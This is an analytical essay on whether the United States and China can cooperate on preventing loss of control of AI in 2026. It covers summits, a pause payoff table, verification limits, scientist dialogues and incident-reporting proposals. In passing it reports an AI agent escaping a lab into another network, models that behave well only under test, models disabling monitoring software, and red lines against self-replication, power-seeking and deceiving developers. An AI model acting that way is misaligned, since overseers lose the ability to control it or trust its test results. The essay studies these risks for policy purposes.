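China and the United States both fear losing control of AI. The argument that they can therefore cooperate to prevent it depends on four premises.

1. Officials in both countries mean the same thing by losing control of AI.
2. They mean what they say.
3. Their shared interest in preventing it outweighs their rivalry.
4. Each country can check whether the other is keeping its promises.

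The first two premises are only partly true. Chinese and American speakers often mean different things by "control", though they can describe the same runaway AI agent. Some Chinese officials seem sincere in their warnings, but the leadership still prioritizes growth. Neither problem has to prevent cooperation, because two governments can make the same promise for different reasons. The other two premises matter more because they determine how much each government can safely promise.

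### Shared interest and rivalry

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). A shared fear of catastrophe may therefore not be enough for the two countries to cooperate.

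Suppose each country must decide whether to pause its most advanced AI work for three months. The chance of a disastrous loss of control is 2% if both pause, 6% if only one does, and 10% if neither does. Each country would lose 1,000 points in a disaster. A country that continues while the other pauses gains a lead, and the country that pauses loses as much as the other gains. The table shows a country's expected loss for two values of that lead.

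| What the two countries do | Cost if the lead is worth 30 | Cost if the lead is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 20 | 20 |
| It continues and the other pauses | 30 | 10 |
| It pauses and the other continues | 90 | 110 |
| Both continue | 100 | 100 |

If the lead is worth 30 points, each country does better by pausing, whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement. If it is worth 50, each does better by continuing either way. Both then lose 100 points, although they would have lost only 20 by pausing together. Two governments can therefore sincerely fear a disaster, know that a joint pause would be best for both, and still refuse to pause. An agreement would help only if each could see that the other had stopped.

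Nobody knows the real values, but American leaders talk as if a lead were worth a great deal. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins". When Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic that month, he warned that Chinese companies pulling ahead would endanger national security. Xi played down the rivalry at the White House, saying the two countries "may have competition, but they may cooperate even more". But he wanted looser American controls on chips, which gave him a reason to sound conciliatory.

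A pause is the hardest kind of cooperation because it could change who is ahead. Other measures are much less likely to do that. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea but did not limit the size of either navy. Graylin, in his report with colleagues, sees it as a precedent for AI because both countries "expected to remain adversaries". The third premise is therefore plausible for warnings about accidents but doubtful for a slowdown.

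### Whether anyone can check

How easily one country can check on another depends on the promise.

| Promise | What the other country could see | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| To report serious AI incidents | Break-ins to its own systems | Escapes that a laboratory stops and keeps quiet |
| To keep people involved in military decisions | The attack itself | Whether an officer really considered it or only pressed a button |
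| To test models before release | Published results and the behaviour of released models | A model that behaves well only during tests |
| To pause the most advanced training | Perhaps the electricity that large data centres use | What the computers are working on |

Chinese developers' preference for open-weight models makes the third promise easier for Americans to check. American testers can download Kimi K3 and examine it for months without asking anyone, but Chinese testers can't do this with the best American models. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Neither country can test the other's models before they are released, and a model can escape before then, as OpenAI's did.

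Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Chinese researchers want access to the systems they are supposed to evaluate, and that people in Washington can easily take their requests as an attempt to obtain American technology. Meanwhile, close cooperation between American laboratories and their government may convince Beijing that those laboratories are part of the American security state.

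At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Even small agreements may be hard to verify. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, for example, has never had an inspection system.

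MacCarthy and Schonander avoid the problem of checking compliance by arguing that the two governments shouldn't negotiate over AI risk at all. They want experts to exchange testing methods and safeguards regularly, and each government to adopt whatever it finds useful. They borrow Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which neither side's precautions depend on the other's. Their example is from 2024, when Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader made a concession to get the other's promise, since each already thought the policy sensible.

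This is a realistic way to begin, but it limits what the talks can achieve. In the example above, parallel action could produce a pause when the lead is worth 30 points, because each country would choose to pause anyway, but not when the lead is worth 50. Other experts want more from the talks. Paul Triolo thinks they could set up a way to manage crises and define red lines, and Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants them to place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

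### Beijing in May

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, neither government's main account of the summit mentioned AI. China's account was the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), which covers the talks on 14 May. The American account was the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which discusses 200 Boeing aircraft and the reopening of China's market to American beef.

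On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the Chinese and US leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had still not issued a parallel statement when Asia Society published its analysis. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did say that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models out of the hands of "nonstate actors". Such a protocol would address misuse by terrorists or criminals, not loss of control, and Guo spoke only of promoting AI's development and improving its governance.

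The dialogue largely revived an earlier one. According to Fudan University, Xi and Biden agreed on the original in San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That channel ended with the change of American president. Analysts disagree about why the participants in Geneva could not turn an exchange of views into joint work. MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into trade and politics. Asia Society says the whole channel was run by generalist diplomats and security officials who lacked technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

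### The White House in September

In the days before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first under Trump. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

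On 22 September, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, Xi said beside him that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) notes that the leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

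The White House published the results late the next day. The two governments would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and would set up a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other.

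The White House said that China and the United States had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", instead of AI, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same dialogue and channel under the name "AI". This difference in terms is harmless because everyone knew which technology they meant. A disagreement about what counts as an "incident" would be more serious.

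The White House also set a limit on the dialogue. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that talks with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The table compares three accounts of what they agreed or discussed about AI. Trump's account comes from a brief news summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's account comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent gave his account on television the day after the meeting, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve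 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Account | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Agreement on "minimum guardrails" and a shared interest in superintelligence | What the guardrails are and what superintelligence means |
| China | Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control | Guardrails, military decisions and any reply by Trump about AI |
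| Bessent | Agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | How either country would ensure this |

The accounts don't contradict one another, but China's omits the agreement that Bessent described. It may have come up in conversation without becoming a formal result, or Beijing may have preferred not to publicise a promise about its armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

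Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second. Neither rule would do much about loss of control in general, since a model could escape from a laboratory without taking any military action.

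Xi's wording changed slightly between the White House talks in September and Shenzhen. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's account of the White House talks, in which Xi suggested that the two sides "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and said separately that AI must remain under human control. In Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, he wanted the two countries to coordinate on keeping AI under human control as well. The new wording moves a little way from sharing a principle toward working on it together, though a few words in official summaries are weak evidence of a policy change.

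Events that same week showed how narrow American support for cooperation was. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global AI rules, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The US government evidently considers talks with China about AI incidents compatible with limiting China's computing power and opposing global rules.

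China prefers broader institutions, but these may not prioritize loss of control either. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Graylin describes the organization's purpose as building infrastructure and skills in developing countries. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group at a UN dialogue on AI that month to put this kind of capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

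### What scientists have agreed

Scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. The first International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting took place at Ditchley Park in England on 18–20 October 2023. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among those who wrote the meeting's statement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the IDAIS meetings to the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons and won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

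| Meeting | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park), October 2023 | Global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that AI development should not cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Misalignment and human control |
| London, April 2026 | AI-driven attacks |

The Beijing red lines covered both loss of control and misuse. AI systems were not to copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their developers.

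The scientists focused on keeping advanced systems under human control in Shanghai, but on AI-driven attacks in London. They may have been responding to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. MacCarthy and Schonander consider that announcement the turning point for reviving the talks between the governments. The scientists may also have wanted a subject that officials were readier to discuss. They could have changed focus for either reason without becoming less afraid of losing control of AI.

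The statements are good evidence that leading scientists from both countries can agree on specific dangers, but weaker evidence of broad support, because the same people keep signing them. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and he also signed the Shanghai one. The scientists cannot make commitments for any government, but Asia Society considers Yao, Zeng Yi, Zhou Bowen and others the most likely source of the technical expertise and trust that official talks will need. It also says American officials have not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

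### Starting with loss of control or misuse

Americans who want cooperation disagree about which danger to raise first. In April 2026 Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren, who work at three American policy organisations, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing arguing that loss of control was a risk neither country could manage alone. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they conclude that there is a basis for structured dialogue on this risk.

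Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained technical ways to supervise systems too complex for people to oversee alone. Kelly, a former FBI agent, presented a method from intelligence work called "indications and warning", in which analysts decide in advance which signs would precede a crisis and then watch for them. Field hospitals moving towards a border might be a sign of a coming invasion, and models disabling their monitoring software more often might be a sign of a coming loss of control.

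After returning from Shanghai in July, Graylin gave the opposite advice. He expects proposals about loss of control to gain little support in China and thinks joint work against people who would use AI for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons has a better chance. He bases this on how little attention Chinese regulators and companies seemed to pay to loss of control.

Both accounts rest on private conversations. Kelly and colleagues quote none of the researchers, officials and industry representatives they met, many of them at forums whose guests may have been unusually open to cooperation. Graylin's contacts included people closer to the companies and regulators whose cooperation would matter most. But his forecast predates TC260's third framework, which warns in detail about loss of control. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen also make it harder to argue that Beijing would reject the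 subject.

American officials may be just as large an obstacle to making loss of control the first topic of cooperation. Bessent's proposals have concerned nonstate actors, national security incidents and military decisions. Kelly and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal profile that described an effort inside the administration to monitor dangers including runaway systems, but the United States has not publicly proposed working with China on those systems.

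Misuse is an easier subject in one respect, because neither government wants terrorists to have a biological weapon, and neither would fall behind in the AI race by helping to prevent it. Cyberattacks are much more awkward, since each government suspects the other of carrying them out. Asia Society mentions recent revelations of Chinese operations against American infrastructure, and China's security minister has given similar warnings about American models.

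Starting with misuse could also delay talks on loss of control until it is too late. If officials spend three years negotiating over biological weapons and another five agreeing on tests for deception, the second agreement would arrive in 2034. Asia Society expects talks to begin with cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to reach recursive self-improvement and loss of control only "in the most optimistic scenario".

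The incident channel could avoid this choice, because the victim of an attack often can't tell misuse from loss of control. Suppose engineers at a Shanghai power company find an American AI agent in their network. American spies may have sent it, a criminal may be using it, or it may have escaped from a test in California. The company's records might look the same in all three cases, but Beijing should respond very differently to each. If the agent escaped, a prompt call from Washington explaining what had happened and how to stop it could protect the power supply and prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

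A call between the two governments would help only if Washington knew the truth and Beijing believed it. OpenAI took a week or more to recognise its own agent at Hugging Face, and a channel between governments would have been useless during that time.

### Distrust and export controls

People Graylin met in China were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Americans have reasons to be suspicious too. According to a commentary on a Fudan University website, a White House memorandum issued before the May summit accused mainly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns to train their models on the output of American ones. A company that believes a competitor is copying its models will be reluctant to show that competitor's government how it tests them.

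Export controls are the main Chinese grievance. Graylin most often heard requests to remove Chinese companies from American restriction lists. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". An American proposal to limit the most capable models could look like another chip restriction, especially if it let America's leading laboratories stay ahead.

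MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks, and McGuire, who favours tighter controls, agrees. Graylin would link the two, and suggests removing a few less sensitive companies from the export control lists as a conditional, reversible trial. Separation protects the safety talks from a trade dispute, but it also means Washington can't use them to offer Beijing something it badly wants. Events in 2026 support separation for modest measures, since the leaders still discussed human control of AI three days after new chip restrictions. A joint slowdown would be harder to separate from chips, because computing power largely determines who could catch up during it.

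### Shared terms and tests

Graylin's most practical proposal is for China and the United States to agree on how to describe AI incidents, what a report should contain and which cases are urgent. The idea came from a session at the Shanghai conference that drew on private international law, which lets countries with different laws deal with the same case. For example, a couple who marry in France usually remain married when they move to Japan, although the marriage laws differ. Similarly, China and the United States could exchange incident reports without adopting the same AI rules.

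The channel's usefulness would depend on how its reporting rule was worded. The broad Tsinghua definition of *shikong* would lead to too many trivial reports, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition would exclude even the Hugging Face break-in. A better rule would require a call within six hours if a system left its test environment, entered someone else's computers, or kept running after its operators tried to stop it. Both sides can recognise these facts, so the rule would work without a shared definition of loss of control.

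Mutual recognition of tests is more ambitious. Each country would accept the other's results on agreed tests, much as some countries accept one another's safety certificates for machinery. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a Chinese model did not resist being shut down, American evaluators could rely on that result instead of repeating the test. Several people also told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

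The tests would have to exclude political content, since an American agency could hardly certify that a chatbot complied with Chinese censorship. The evaluators would also need to repeat some of each other's tests without warning, in case a model had detected the first test. These arrangements would make checking easier but would not prove that an untested model in another laboratory was safe.

Neither government has an institution that could easily run such a system. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because the people who know most about testing models have little power over companies, while powerful agencies often lack that knowledge. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing frontier models but cannot stop a release. The White House forced out the center's new head four days after he started in April 2026, and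 in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. Bessent leads the talks with China, but the Treasury has only a small AI staff.

China's closest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, does no testing itself. China's foreign ministry can negotiate, but it cannot give orders to the internet regulator, the security services or the army. So a Chinese diplomat and a Treasury official could agree on a shared list of incidents, but each would still have to persuade several more powerful agencies at home to use it.
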